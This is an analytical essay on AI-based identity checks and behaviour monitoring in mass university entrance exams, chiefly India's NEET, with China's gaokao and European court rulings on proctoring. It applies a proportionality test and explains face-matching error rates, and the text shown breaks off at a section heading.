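# AI Surveillance in High-Stakes Public Examinations: Proportionality, False Flags and Human Review

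## How entrance examinations identify and watch candidates

AI surveillance of examinations is the use of software to check candidates' identities and watch how they behave during the test. It is used mainly in the national public entrance examinations that decide who gets a university place. The software compares a candidate's face or fingerprint with a stored record, scans camera footage for behaviour that resembles cheating and, after the examination, searches the answers for odd patterns. If it detects a possible irregularity in a candidate's identity or behaviour, it raises an automated signal called a flag. A flag does not establish that anybody cheated, and most disputes about these systems are about what an examination authority may do to a candidate on the basis of one.

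Much depends on a single afternoon in India's medical entrance test, NEET. The National Testing Agency (NTA), which also runs the engineering entrance test JEE Main, normally holds it once a year. For the sitting of 21 June 2026, some 2.28 million people registered and 1,999,895 turned up, according to The Hitavada's *Over 2.7 lakh candidates skipped NEET-UG re-test* (2026). About 1.1 million qualified to compete for roughly 137,000 places in medicine and other courses, as reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Expected 640 marks, got 38’* (2026), so rank decides who gets a place. Candidates' scores are very close together. In the official score counts reported by Saha (2026) in *NEET 2026 re-exam results OUT*, some 80,000 candidates scored between 500 and 599 out of 720, an average of about 800 per mark.

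China's national college entrance examination, the gaokao, is several times larger, with 12.9 million people registered in 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026).

### The frauds

Identity checks exist to stop impersonation, in which a stronger student (a "solver", in Indian usage) sits the paper under the candidate's name. Kumar reported in *NEET-UG Re-Exam Solver Gang Busted In Lakhisarai* that, according to police in the Lakhisarai district of Bihar, medical students had agreed to sit the June 2026 paper for 3 to 4 million rupees. Sums like these can pay for forged documents, and perhaps for help from a staff member.

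Other candidates come in person and cheat inside by copying from a neighbour, whispering or smuggling in a device. In Hyderabad, an 18-year-old reached the school at about seven in the morning, hours before the June paper, and hid a phone in a washroom flush tank, according to the police account in MedBound Times' *NEET-UG 2026 Re-Exam Held for Over 22 Lakh Students Amid Tight Security* (2026). The usual defences against devices are signal jammers and body searches, with cameras as a backup.

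A leaked paper is a different problem, because the cheating happens before the candidate sits down. The June sitting took place only because of an alleged leak. The NTA had held NEET on 3 May 2026 but cancelled it on 12 May, when the government referred the matter to the Central Bureau of Investigation, the federal police agency, according to News On AIR's *NEET Exam for admission to undergraduate medical education cancelled over paper leak* (2026). Police in Rajasthan had found a PDF of about 150 pages on students' phones, containing more than 400 questions, of which about 120 reportedly matched the real paper, according to South First's *NEET UG-2026 cancelled after paper leak row* (2026).

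The cancelled examination was under heavy surveillance. The NTA told a parliamentary committee that it had cameras in every room at 5,432 centres on 3 May, AI tools analysing the feeds, and data analytics to look for anomalies in the answers afterwards (NDTV, 2026). It also said that it first received information about malpractice late in the evening of 7 May, four days after the examination. In NDTV's account, the agency did not attribute that information to the cameras or the analytics. Room cameras would not be expected to identify a candidate who had memorised leaked answers at home, because that candidate sits still, looks at the paper and writes. Cameras bought in response to a leak protect against copying and devices, and an authority has to justify the purchase on those grounds.

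### A candidate's path through the system

Under the rules the NTA introduced for 2026, the NEET application form requires a live photograph, which the candidate takes with a webcam or phone. Earlier applicants could upload an ordinary portrait. An official said in ThePrint's *From new year, NTA to verify candidates in NEET, JEE* (2025) that the agency would also check this photograph against the candidate's record in Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system. If the two faces do not match, the candidate can be flagged for the first time. A flag is probably least harmful at this stage, since there is still time to correct a record or take a better picture.

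The check that Indian officials describe at the examination gate is verification, or one-to-one matching, in which software compares a live face or fingerprint with the record of the person the candidate claims to be. The news agency PTI explained in The Week's *NTA to introduce facial biometric verification live photography in major entrance exams* (2025) that the software measures features such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the nose, builds a digital template from them and compares it with the stored data. In identification, or one-to-many matching, the software searches a whole database for a face or fingerprint, for example to find one person sitting for several candidates. Delhi police did something similar at an AI summit in February 2026, comparing faces on live camera video with databases of suspects, according to Global Voices' *India’s race to adopt AI sparks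 a deeper question* (2026).

Either operation can make two kinds of error. In a false match, the software treats samples from two people as coming from one. In a false non-match, it fails to match two samples from the same person. A false positive is a flag against a candidate who did nothing wrong. At the gate, it is usually a false non-match, and in a search for duplicates it is usually a false match with a stranger. False non-matches have already occurred in Indian welfare services. A government nutrition app failed to match women whose faces had changed through pregnancy, illness or age with their years-old Aadhaar photographs, according to a Global Voices account of an investigation by the fact-checking group Decode. Examination candidates are mostly teenagers, whose faces change too.

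On exam day, state police and NTA staff each search the candidate, whose fingerprint or face is also checked against Aadhaar. For June, the NTA doubled the number of people doing the biometric checks to 48,448, according to Business Today's *Jammers, 1.38 lakh CCTV cameras* (2026). A mismatch is the second point at which a flag can arise, and now it can trigger an adverse action, meaning any step that harms a candidate, such as refused entry, an interruption, a withheld or cancelled result, or a ban. The NTA has an exception procedure for failed checks, but time is short. The gates closed at 1.30 pm for a 2 pm start, and staff turned away a number of latecomers, according to The New Indian Express' *NEET-UG retest concludes smoothly; students say paper was tougher than cancelled exam* (2026).

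Each examination room has two invigilators and at least one camera. In June the NTA counted 138,560 cameras in more than 95,000 rooms, or about three cameras for every two rooms, with about 21 candidates in each room. An officer at every centre monitored the local feeds, about 25 of them on average. More than 100 virtual observers watched centrally, and ministries, states and districts also ran control rooms. Divided among the virtual observers alone, the cameras would have come to well over a thousand each, which explains the appeal of software that picks out which feeds to check.

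Reports differ on when the software flagged candidates. Business Today wrote only that AI tools would analyse the footage and flag anomalies, whereas Free Press Journal's *NEET UG 2026 On June 21* (2026) reports that they flag suspicious activity live. The timing matters to candidates because a live flag can bring an invigilator to the desk, and an innocent candidate then loses composure and some of the three and a quarter hours allowed. A flag from a recording does not disturb the examination, but the candidate may learn of it weeks later and have to explain a head movement they no longer remember.

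After the exam, the NTA uses analytics to search the responses for suspicious patterns. Its public account does not explain the method, but analyses of this kind commonly look for pairs of candidates who share too many of the same wrong answers. Such a flag is based on statistical similarity, so a candidate can be flagged even if nobody saw them do anything wrong. Meanwhile, the NTA continues the normal results process. In 2026, according to Saha's timeline, it published a provisional answer key on 25 June, showed candidates their scanned answer sheets from 13 to 15 July and declared results on 16 July. It then issues the All India Rank, and separate central and state bodies allot places in a process called counselling.

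The gravest consequences come when an authority withholds or cancels a result. In a case before the Delhi High Court (2026), the NTA argued that it could withhold a result because the JEE Main rules provide for cancelling the results of candidates who use unfair means. This was one party's submission about the engineering test. The rule, as the agency described it, applies to candidates who cheated, but does not specify how the agency decides that a flagged candidate did so. Nigeria's examination authorities have also withheld results over suspected malpractice. Even withholding a result during counselling can do lasting harm, because the places may be gone by the time the authority clears the candidate.

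### Deployments in India, China and Turkey

India's move to face matching began with the previous NEET scandal, in 2024. After allegations of leaks and malpractice, the government set up a committee under K. Radhakrishnan, a former head of the national space agency, which recommended capturing candidates' biometric data and verifying their identity through Aadhaar. In May 2025 the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, tested face authentication at selected NEET centres in Delhi with the NTA and the government's IT agency. The contactless system compared faces with the Aadhaar database in real time. UIDAI (2025) reported "a very high level of accuracy and efficiency" but did not say how many centres and candidates were involved, or how many genuine candidates the system failed to recognise.

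Officials nevertheless treated the trial as sufficient. By the end of 2025 they were planning face checks at all centres for the major entrance examinations, starting with JEE Main in January 2026. At the NEET re-examination on 21 June the NTA reported Aadhaar-based biometric and facial authentication at every one of its centres, 5,440 of them in India by its count, along with cameras, jammers and searches. Around 700,000 officials, police included, took part in an operation that the agency put together in 37 days, according to News On AIR's *NEET-UG 2026 Re-Examination Conducted Amid Tight Security; Over 20 Lakh Candidates Appear* (2026). (The "over 20 lakh", or two million, was the figure on the day; the later official count fell 105 short of it.)

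Global Voices reported that by 2025 authorities in the Indian states of Uttar Pradesh, Bihar and Karnataka had also used camera systems in state examinations that track gestures, phone use and signs such as unusual eye movements, and notify invigilators.

Press reports describe China's systems in the most concrete detail, though the systems differ from province to province. Zhao Yimeng (2025), in *AI surveillance to ensure safe, fair gaokao*, reports that the software in Hubei looks for whispering, looking around, copying, prohibited items, and answering questions too early or too late. An honest but nervous candidate might do several of these things. In Yangjiang, a city in Guangdong, all 15 examination sites used AI-assisted invigilation in 2025. An executive at the local branch of China Telecom, whose technology the system uses, said that it compares footage with models of 40 types of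 abnormal behaviour and alerts proctors, who then verify the alert (Zhao Ruinan, 2025, *Real-time AI surveillance targets college entrance exam cheating*). The figure of 40 describes only this system, not the gaokao as a whole.

The Chinese accounts all suggest that human supervisors make the decisions. The examination centre of Ganzhou, in Jiangxi, told students that officials would review what the system flagged, and Hubei's authority reserved penalties for confirmed violations. The most explicit assurance, that final decisions "still rest with human exam supervisors", is weaker evidence because Zhao Ruinan took it from a social media post by someone who had sat the examination in Guangdong the year before. None of these accounts describes how long supervisors spend reviewing an alert, what they look at, or how often they reject one.

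In 2026, Turkey's education ministry announced plans for AI-supported cameras and card-based entry in schools and at the LGS, the national high school entrance examination. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Turkey to Deploy AI-Powered Surveillance for School and Exam Security*, classes the systems as planned and not yet in use. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is weak evidence for any detail beyond the announcement.

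### What is announced and what is documented

There is little doubt that the Indian equipment existed and ran on a very large scale, but nearly all the evidence of how well it worked comes from the authority that deployed it. NDTV (2026) reported that the day after the re-examination, the NTA's director general, Abhishek Singh, called it "as error-free and as flawless as it can be". On the day itself, Singh had said that biometric and face checks had stopped a few people with fake admit cards and fake Aadhaar cards from sitting the exam for others. He promised exact numbers once the centres had reported, but no such count appears to have followed.

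In the best-documented case of impersonation, police in Lakhisarai arrested 30 people, including nine alleged impersonators and 18 members of the biometric staff. One of the alleged impersonators, a fourth-year medical student, had entered a centre posing as an employee of the biometric company, Kumar reported. The investigation continued for months. Jagran's *NEET फर्जीवाड़े में बड़ा एक्शन* (2026) reports that on 9 October the state's economic offences unit, which had already charged 14 others, arrested a man on suspicion of having taken the contract for biometric verification in Lakhisarai and colluded in letting impersonators in. No court has yet tested the allegations.

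MedBound Times reports that discrepancies in documents, photographs and biometric records helped to raise suspicion there, so the checks were of some use. But a local official told Kumar that the administration had received information beforehand, including a few names, and that staff ran one man's biometric check several times while he tried to mislead them. The checks were therefore combined with a tip-off and persistent questioning. If the police are right, the weak point was the people operating the system, and a more accurate face matcher would not fix that.

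There is even less evidence about the cameras. The NTA's published statements do not include the number of flags the software raised in June, or how many of them a person reviewed and upheld. In the Hyderabad case, invigilators became suspicious because the candidate had spent so long in the washroom, and no AI alert was reported to have played a part. A parliamentary committee praised the security of the re-examination on 1 July, but the measures listed in Telangana Today's *Parliamentary panel backs multi-phase NEET-UG to ease logistics* (2026) were restrictions on the messaging service Telegram, monitoring of WhatsApp channels and a redesigned question paper. The cameras may have deterred a great many people from cheating, but this is hard to establish, because an examination hall would be just as quiet if few candidates had meant to cheat.

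None of the official statements cited for India, China or Turkey includes an error rate, either for matching faces or for flagging behaviour. Without one, "very high" accuracy could mean very different numbers of errors at this scale. If the gate check wrongly rejected one genuine candidate in a thousand, that would be about 2,000 people on one June afternoon; at one in a hundred, it would be 20,000. According to Global Voices' summary, the Indian legal non-profit SFLC.in has complained of too little information about oversight and data retention in the country's AI surveillance, and about how a person can contest a misidentification, which is the most urgent of these issues for a candidate at the gate.

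## Deciding whether a surveillance measure is proportionate

An examination authority has to decide whether to install a surveillance system before it knows how often the system will make mistakes in its own exam halls. Courts in India and Europe judge such decisions by a proportionality test. To pass, a measure must meet all of the test's requirements: it must have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, serve that aim, be necessary, and have benefits that outweigh its harms. Even a very accurate face matcher therefore fails if no law authorises it, as does a lawful camera that does nothing against the fraud the authority bought it to prevent.

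The proportionality test applies to each measure separately, although authorities tend to announce their technology as a package. The test gives quite different results for three common measures: a one-to-one face check at the gate, a one-to-many search of all candidates' faces for duplicates, and software that analyses behaviour in the room throughout the examination.

### The test in India and in Europe

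In August 2017 nine judges of India's Supreme Court held unanimously in Puttaswamy v. Union of India that the Constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. The case began as a retired judge's challenge to Aadhaar. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, writing for four of the nine, held that the state may intrude on privacy only if a law authorises the intrusion, it pursues a legitimate aim, and the means are rationally connected to that aim and proportionate to the need. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul added a requirement for procedural safeguards against abuse.

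A year later, a five-judge bench ruled on Aadhaar itself. The majority divided proportionality into a legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance. It took this scheme from a 2016 judgment that upheld a common entrance test for private medical colleges. Under the scheme, a measure is necessary only if no less restrictive one would work equally well. The word "equally" gives an authority considerable latitude, since it can nearly always argue that a less restrictive check would catch slightly fewer cheats.

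European law has almost the same stages. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights permits a limit on privacy or data protection only if the limit is set out in law, leaves the essence of the right intact, and is necessary for an aim of general interest. The practical differences come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 bans processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest that a law spells out. The regulation also requires organisations to assess high-risk processing before they begin it, and regulators can fine those that do not. It binds private universities as well as ministries, whereas India's constitutional test mainly restrains the state. Candidates in India who want to invoke that test have mostly had to go to court, usually after the examination.

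### The legal basis for Aadhaar checks

The 2018 majority upheld most of the Aadhaar Act, including Section 7, which lets the government require Aadhaar for subsidies, benefits and services. According to BloombergQuint's *Aadhaar*, the majority limited that power to benefits paid for from the Consolidated Fund of India, the government's main account. In the opinion, as Business Standard quoted it, the majority held that NEET, JEE and other entrance examinations "cannot make the requirement of Aadhaar mandatory" because they are outside Section 7 "and are not backed by any law".

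Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of Aadhaar Act* gives a narrower reason, that these examinations are neither services nor benefits of the state. The longer wording seems to allow Parliament to pass a law requiring Aadhaar for NEET, and a court would then have to apply the remaining stages to that law.

The outcome would be uncertain. In the same judgment, the Supreme Court of India let the government demand Aadhaar from income-tax payers but struck down as disproportionate the rules linking it to bank accounts and mobile numbers. The majority objected that the banking rule treated every account holder as a suspect. Taking biometrics from two million mostly teenage candidates to find a few impersonators is open to the same objection. An authority could answer that candidates, unlike account holders, compete for the same scarce places, so one person's fraud directly harms another.

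After the judgment, a February notification from India's Ministry of Education (2022) allowed the NTA to perform Aadhaar authentication "on voluntary basis" to remove duplicate applications from the same candidate, authenticate candidates and prevent impersonation. The notification relies on a 2019 amendment to the Aadhaar Act, which also forbids organisations from denying a service to anyone who refuses authentication or cannot complete it. Other ministries have also made authentication voluntary. The notification from India's Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs (2026) requires that people be told about the alternatives, and lists a tax card and a voter card. An examination authority would have to accept other identification as well, since many of its candidates are too young to vote.

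It is hard to tell how voluntary the NEET checks are in practice. The 2026 application form introduced Aadhaar eKYC, an electronic check against the Aadhaar record, according to Careers360. *NEET UG 2026 exam big update* (2026) reported that in January the NTA advised applicants to update their Aadhaar details to avoid "discrepancies, grievances or rejection at a later stage". By June the agency reported Aadhaar-based authentication at every centre. This does not prove that it turned anyone away for lacking Aadhaar or declining to use it, but a candidate who reads "rejection" in an official notice is unlikely to treat the check as optional. Legally, the check stays within the notification if a candidate who refuses it can use a passport or a school document instead and reach a desk without losing time.

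Even then, the notification fits only one of the three measures well, an optional one-to-one check at the gate. It fits a one-to-many search badly because Aadhaar authentication establishes whether a person matches a single Aadhaar number. That can reveal two applications under one number, but not one solver's face on several candidates' forms. To find the solver, the authority would have to search its own photographs, which would need a separate legal basis. The notification does not mention cameras or behaviour. The government created the NTA in 2017 as a registered society, not by an Act of Parliament, so the agency did not start out with a statute of its own to rely on.

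In September 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over software that supervised remote examinations during the pandemic. According to *The Italian Data Protection Authority fines Italian university Bocconi for unlawful processing*, an account by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, the software photographed the student and the identity document, recorded video, and logged keystrokes and the time of each response. Afterwards it gave the professor a set of warning flags and a "review priority". The Garante held that the software processed biometric data, even though it did not compare the face with any database, because it analysed the face to confirm that the same person stayed in front of the camera. It classed the flags as profiling because they evaluated the student's behaviour and reliability.

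The Garante reasoned that a university awarding degrees with legal value, whether public or private, performs a public task and therefore needs a law that specifies the main features of the processing, which Italy did not have. Leaving the final decision to the professor did not help Bocconi's case. The Corte di Cassazione, in *Ordinanza n. 12967 del 13/05/2024* (2024), likewise held that university proctoring software of this kind processes biometric data even if a person makes the final check. Human review may make the results more accurate, but it cannot supply a missing legal basis. Constructor Tech's *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined* (2026) reports that Bocconi's fine now stands at €150,000 after court proceedings, but the company sells proctoring software and its page is weak evidence for the figure.

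### Consent when refusal costs the examination

An authority without a law authorising its surveillance will be tempted to rely on candidates' consent, as Bocconi did. The Garante found that Bocconi's students had not consented freely, because their only alternative was to sit the paper in person during a pandemic, under arrangements they had to agree with the professor. They might reasonably have feared for their health, and feared that refusing would harm their standing.

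Another Italian university, the online e-Campus, went further. Its teacher-training course used face recognition to confirm attendance and asked participants for consent, but presented that consent as compulsory for following the course and gaining the qualification (Garante Privacy, 2026). The university was fined €50,000, according to MLex's *Italian university receives €50,000 fine for data protection violation* (2026). Ticking a compulsory consent box shows that a candidate wanted to sit the examination, but it is poor evidence that they agreed to anything else.

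The University of Erfurt, in Germany, lost on a more basic point. Between June 2020 and February 2021, a student there sat 12 remote examinations, some of them practice papers. Software photographed her face at irregular intervals and compared it with a reference picture. If the match fell below 99 per cent, the software would alert the examiner, who was to hear the student's explanation and could open cheating proceedings. Her score never fell that low, but the higher regional court of Thuringia still held the face matching unlawful and awarded her €200 (Thüringer OLG, 2025).

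The university argued that the student had consented by choosing to sit the examination at home, one of five options on a form. The court rejected this because the GDPR requires explicit consent. The university would have had to explain the biometric processing to her, and she would have had to make a declaration referring to it. The university also argued that she had already made her biometric data public by posting photographs on Instagram. The court replied that posting a photograph had only made it possible for others to extract biometric data from it.

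After winning at first instance, the University of Erfurt published a statement, *Software-supported monitoring for electronic remote exams*, which said that students gave written consent "in order to be able to take" the remote examination. The appeal court found no such explicit declaration from this student. If there had been one, the Italian objection would probably have come next. The form had four other options. Three were for students who lacked a webcam, a good connection or a computer, and the fourth was to withdraw and wait until the pandemic rules lifted. On a strict reading, a student who had working equipment but disliked face matching could only postpone the examination.

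Many NEET candidates are under 18, which makes consent weaker still. The 2018 Aadhaar majority held that children could enrol only with their parents' consent and should have the option to leave on reaching adulthood, though Business Standard noted that the judge did not clarify how an exit would work. A parent who has paid for years of coaching faces much the same pressure as the child, so a parent's signature does little to make the consent freer. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which the government is bringing into force in phases, counts everyone under 18 as a child and restricts the tracking and behavioural monitoring of children. It has exemptions for educational institutions, but an examination agency does not teach, and it is unclear whether it would qualify.

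When a national examination is the only route to a medical degree, candidates' consent to surveillance cannot replace a law authorising it. Consent has some value if the examination authority offers another way to prove identity and does not penalise candidates who refuse.

### What each measure can stop

Nobody in these disputes seriously contests the aim of protecting exams. Aaron Ogletree, a chemistry student who sued Cleveland State University over a camera scan of his bedroom, accepted that this aim was legitimate.

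The authorities' case is stronger than the privacy rulings suggest. Places are limited, so every successful impersonator takes one from somebody who sat the paper honestly. Unlike a wrongly flagged candidate, who can identify the harm and complain about it, that person never learns of the loss and has nobody to sue. Abolishing the checks would still harm candidates, though less visibly, and would give the public less reason to trust the doctors who eventually qualified.

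"Examination integrity" is too broad an aim for the proportionality test. At the suitability stage, the authority has to name a specific kind of fraud and explain how the measure would stop it.

The gate check is meant to catch people who arrive with someone else's admit card. It can do this if the staff who operate it are honest, but police in Lakhisarai allege that some staff there were not.

For NEET, the duplicate search would mainly help across years. All candidates sit the paper on the same afternoon, so one solver can physically replace only one of them, and a search within that sitting would find nothing unless the same face appeared on several applications. The search would be much more useful in an examination held over many sessions, such as JEE Main, where a solver could come back under another name. A search across years might have matched the alleged solvers in Lakhisarai, medical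 students who had presumably sat NEET themselves, to their old photographs. But the authority could run such a search only if it kept the faces of millions of people for years after they had finished with the exam.

Behaviour analysis is meant to detect copying, whispering and hidden phones, so it is at least rationally connected to the aim of preventing cheating. Whether it detects them accurately enough is a separate question.

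None of the three measures does much against a leaked paper, which was the reason for the re-examination of June 2026. A candidate who memorised the answers at home would go unnoticed by room cameras, pass the face check and have no duplicate. Cameras trained on staff and parcels could help at the printing press, in the strongroom or when staff open the packets, in case somebody photographs the paper there. An authority that cites a leak as its reason for watching candidates has failed the suitability stage. It will also overstate the benefit at every later stage, because it is weighing the intrusion against a scandal that the measure could not have prevented.

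Courts have sometimes asked for evidence that a surveillance measure works. In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), the university had asked a student, Ogletree, to show his bedroom to the webcam before a remote test in February 2021. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio treated this as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It weighed the student's privacy interest, the character of the intrusion, the university's concern and the effectiveness of the scan. The university offered little evidence of effectiveness beyond a possible deterrent effect. Ogletree pointed out that a student could keep notes in another room and leave the camera's view to read them. Individual professors or proctors also decided whether to use the scans, and the judge found that such "sporadic and discretionary use" could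 not show that they were truly effective.

The ruling offers useful reasoning but has little force as precedent. The university's appeal ended on 4 December 2023, according to the docket on PacerMonitor, and Benne writes in *The Constitution and Online Exams* that the decision was later vacated for procedural reasons. The decision had also protected only Ogletree. According to Cassulo (2023), in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State Univ*, the injunction barred the university from scanning his room unless he expressly consented or was offered a reasonable alternative.

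### Whether something gentler would do

The necessity stage compares the measure with its alternatives. For identity checks, the obvious alternative is for a person to compare each candidate's face with a card. Bocconi University (2025) tells students in its current privacy notice that they will show a university card or identity document at written examinations in the classroom. An instructor is present for paper-based tests, and students who type on their own laptops also use a locked-down browser. A university can work this way partly because its staff may know the students. At a NEET centre, staff do not know the candidates, and an impersonator may carry a well-made forgery, so a manual check is less restrictive than software but perhaps not as effective. An authority can defend using software at the entrance on that ground.

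The authority then has to choose the least intrusive version of the software. A device at the centre can compare the candidate's face with the photograph from the application form, without querying the national identity system, and delete the facial template once staff have settled the candidate's identity. Candidates who decline the comparison can go to a staffed desk. If the authority rejects such a design, it should be able to say what else the more intrusive one catches.

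To find duplicate applications, the authority can first compare names, birth dates and document numbers, which requires no biometrics. It could then limit the face search to one examination cycle, or to applications that look irregular for another reason. Comparing every face with every other over many years is hard to call necessary until the narrower searches have failed.

NEET already uses invigilators, ordinary cameras, jammers and body searches, so the authority has to show what behaviour analysis software adds to these measures. Staff might get most of the benefit by checking ordinary recordings after an invigilator reports something. The Thuringian court distinguished plain video, where an examiner investigates only after personally noticing something suspicious, from face matching, where the software triggers the investigation.

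The same court rejected the university's public-interest defence. It accepted that keeping examinations going during the pandemic served the public to some degree, but held that this did not require biometric processing without explicit consent, particularly because students could sit examinations in other ways.

Dutch judges were more accommodating. The Amsterdam district court in 2020 and the appeal court in 2021 both refused to stop the University of Amsterdam from using the proctoring program Proctorio, which student representatives had challenged. In an early German case, the higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia also ruled for the university, though only provisionally, when it declined in March 2021 to issue an urgent ban on recording examinations. According to the civil-liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which opposes such recording, the court weighed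 the consequences of a ban and expressly left open whether recording was proportionate. These decisions came when lecture halls were closed or barely open, so they offer less support to an authority that brings its candidates into a supervised room.

Checks without AI can also be intrusive. At South Korea's college entrance examination, which has about 550,000 candidates, officials have inspected glasses and buttons for hidden cameras, and some candidates complained. These inspections leave no biometric record and produce no score, but a stranger looks at or handles a teenager's clothing just before a very important exam, and candidates who need glasses can hardly leave them at home. A few seconds in front of a face scanner might well be less intrusive for them.

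So "no AI" is a poor definition of the less restrictive option. The authority has to compare what each check requires of the candidate, how many honest people it disturbs and what remains afterwards. It should also consider the combined burden of the checks. A NEET candidate in June 2026 went through two body searches and a biometric check and then sat under cameras. If the authority adds another measure, it ought to consider whether it can drop an existing one.

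### Weighing intrusion against gain

Even if no less intrusive measure would work as well, the measure must still pass the balance stage. In Ogletree's case, the scan lasted less than a minute and the judge called it minimally intrusive. Ogletree still won because the camera had entered his home, he had few other options during the pandemic, the university applied its practice inconsistently, and he had only about two hours' warning. The ruling applies only partly to public examination halls, which are not private homes and where most people expect supervision. Its points about warning and consistency are the most relevant. An authority can easily improve its position by telling candidates months ahead what it will do and doing the same at every centre.

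A candidate's age can weaken or strengthen their claim to privacy, depending on the law applied. The Ohio court noted that American law gives schoolchildren in compulsory education a lesser privacy interest because the school acts as their guardian during the day. It did not apply this reasoning to Ogletree, who was an adult. Data protection law, by contrast, tends to give minors more protection. This seems to suit entrance examinations better, because the examining authority meets the candidate for an afternoon and has no duty of care comparable to a school's.

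A cost-benefit table can easily leave out the anxiety that surveillance causes. The Erfurt student said she had feared throughout her examinations that moving her head would lower the match and make the examiner suspect her. The court found this plausible and wrote that a candidate under such software can feel at the mercy of the technology, unable to influence whether it raises a suspicion. *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, quotes a similar concern from the Garante about Bocconi. The Garante worried that the stress of this supervision might affect the accuracy of the anomalies the algorithm detects and so, indirectly, the result itself. Anxious candidates may move more, and a system trained to detect movement would then flag them for it.

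Still, the court put the harm at €200, though the student had asked for at least €1,000, mainly because her fear lasted only as long as the examinations and an alert would have led to a check by a person, not an immediate penalty. The second reason matters for proportionality because the same software becomes more intrusive if a flag can stop somebody at a gate that closes in ten minutes, or hold back a result while other candidates take the places. An authority can therefore make a measure less intrusive by limiting what a flag may trigger, without changing the technology.

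*From data subjects to data suspects*, an academic survey of legal challenges to remote proctoring in Europe, identifies another group that a proportionality assessment can miss: people whom a system treats worse but whom no protected category in discrimination law covers. They could include candidates with tics or those who look away from the page when they think. If there are few such people, errors affecting them will barely change the average error rate.

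On these considerations, the gate check seems the most proportionate measure. It takes seconds, addresses a fraud that police have documented, and leaves little data behind if the authority deletes the templates. The duplicate search is defensible in a narrow form. Continuous behaviour analysis watches every candidate for more than three hours in the hope of catching a few who cheat, and it adds to supervision that already exists. Its benefit is hard to assess because authorities do not publish how many flags their reviewers uphold. Until they do, an authority could test it on recordings from a few centres, with no consequences for candidates, to see how many flags reviewers uphold.

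### Retention, reuse and the written assessment

A check that takes seconds at the gate can intrude on a candidate's privacy for years if the data stays on a server. Unclear rules on deleting that data are a recurring and avoidable problem. The Erfurt student alleged that her university had given three different answers about when it would delete her face images: after six months, immediately after each comparison, and after 80 days. According to Portolano Cavallo, Bocconi had not clearly established its retention periods, and the court in North Rhine-Westphalia doubted whether the rules on deleting recordings were specific enough.

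Quick deletion can hurt a candidate whose movement the software has flagged, because the recording may be the only thing that can clear them. A reasonable rule would be to delete face templates soon after the identity check, delete unflagged footage once the period for complaints has passed, and keep disputed footage until the last appeal is over, with a copy for the candidate.

Reuse is the larger risk over time. An authority that examines more than two million people a year holds recent, correctly named photographs of a large part of a generation. Police would find these useful for searches, and software companies would find them useful for training. India already has a clause that could serve as a model for preventing such reuse. Medical Dialogues' *Aadhaar authentication voluntary for NBE exams, clarifies Health Ministry* reported that the ministry made Aadhaar authentication voluntary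 in national medical examinations run by another board and permitted it "only for the said purpose". That clause covers only Aadhaar authentication, so an authority would have to write its own for photographs and video.

In Europe, all of this belongs in a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR first codified at European level in 2016 (DFN, 2026). The assessment must also be adequate, and an inadequate one was among the faults the Garante found at Bocconi. The NTA reportedly had no privacy impact assessment in 2021. Since then, it has extended face authentication to every NEET centre, and India has passed a data protection act that requires such assessments only from organisations the government designates as significant. No assessment of the 2026 checks appears to be public. The agency could write one voluntarily, and it would cost little compared with the cameras.

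Before deploying a measure, an authority should be able to answer these questions in writing, and should publish the answers except where they would help a cheat:

1. Which fraud is this measure for, how often do we know it to have happened, and would the measure have stopped the last case?
2. Which law or notification authorises it, and does that text cover this use or only a neighbouring one?
3. What happens to a candidate who refuses, or who cannot complete the check, and how many minutes does it cost them?
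4. What did we try that was less intrusive, and what does the new measure add to the invigilators, searches and cameras we already have?
5. How often does it flag honest candidates, at the setting we intend to use and among people of our candidates' age, and who measured that?
6. What may staff do to a candidate on the strength of a flag, and what may they not do until somebody has examined the evidence?
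7. Which data do we and our contractors keep, on what date does each kind disappear, and how does a candidate get a copy of disputed footage first?
8. Can the police, another ministry or the supplier use the data, and under what written rule?
9. How have we explained this to candidates under 18 and their parents, and can those candidates have their records removed when they come of age?
10. Which result would make us switch the measure off, and when will we publish the figures that would show it?

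## Matching faces and fingerprints: thresholds and errors

Matching software accepts or rejects a match depending on whether its score reaches a threshold, which the authority that buys the software can usually change. The same software can therefore be lenient or strict, so a supplier that promises few wrongly rejected candidates has to state the threshold at which that holds.

### From a picture to a score

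A face matcher first finds the face in a photograph, turns it upright and crops it. A neural network then converts the picture into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of the same people until it produces similar lists for pictures of one person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. Few of the numbers correspond to anything a person could point to, although officials often describe the process as measuring eyes and noses. Fingerprint software traditionally records where the ridges end or fork, then counts how many of these points line up in two prints.

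In both cases the software calculates a similarity score and compares it with the threshold, t. This gives two error rates:

- **False non-match rate**, FNMR(t) = the share of same-person comparisons that score below t.
- **False match rate**, FMR(t) = the share of different-person comparisons that score t or higher.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Better photographs or software can reduce both.

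The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs continuous public tests of face matchers. A similarity score is not the probability of a match, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a slide deck updated in December 2025. The University of Erfurt's software would have alerted an examiner at 99 per cent, but that score need not have meant a 99 per cent chance that the right student was there. Each developer also uses its own scale and often changes it between versions, so a threshold that worked before a software update may be wrong after it.

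An authority can often set a fairly low match threshold at an examination gate without letting in many impostors. Suppose 1,000 impostors turn up, each with a random stranger's admit card. With a false match rate of one in a million, the software would let through 0.001 of them on average. With a far more lenient rate of one in 10,000, it would let through 0.1 on average, so probably none, and it would fail to match fewer genuine candidates. However, gangs can pick a solver who resembles the candidate, and false match rates measured on random strangers understate that risk.

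### The arithmetic for two million candidates

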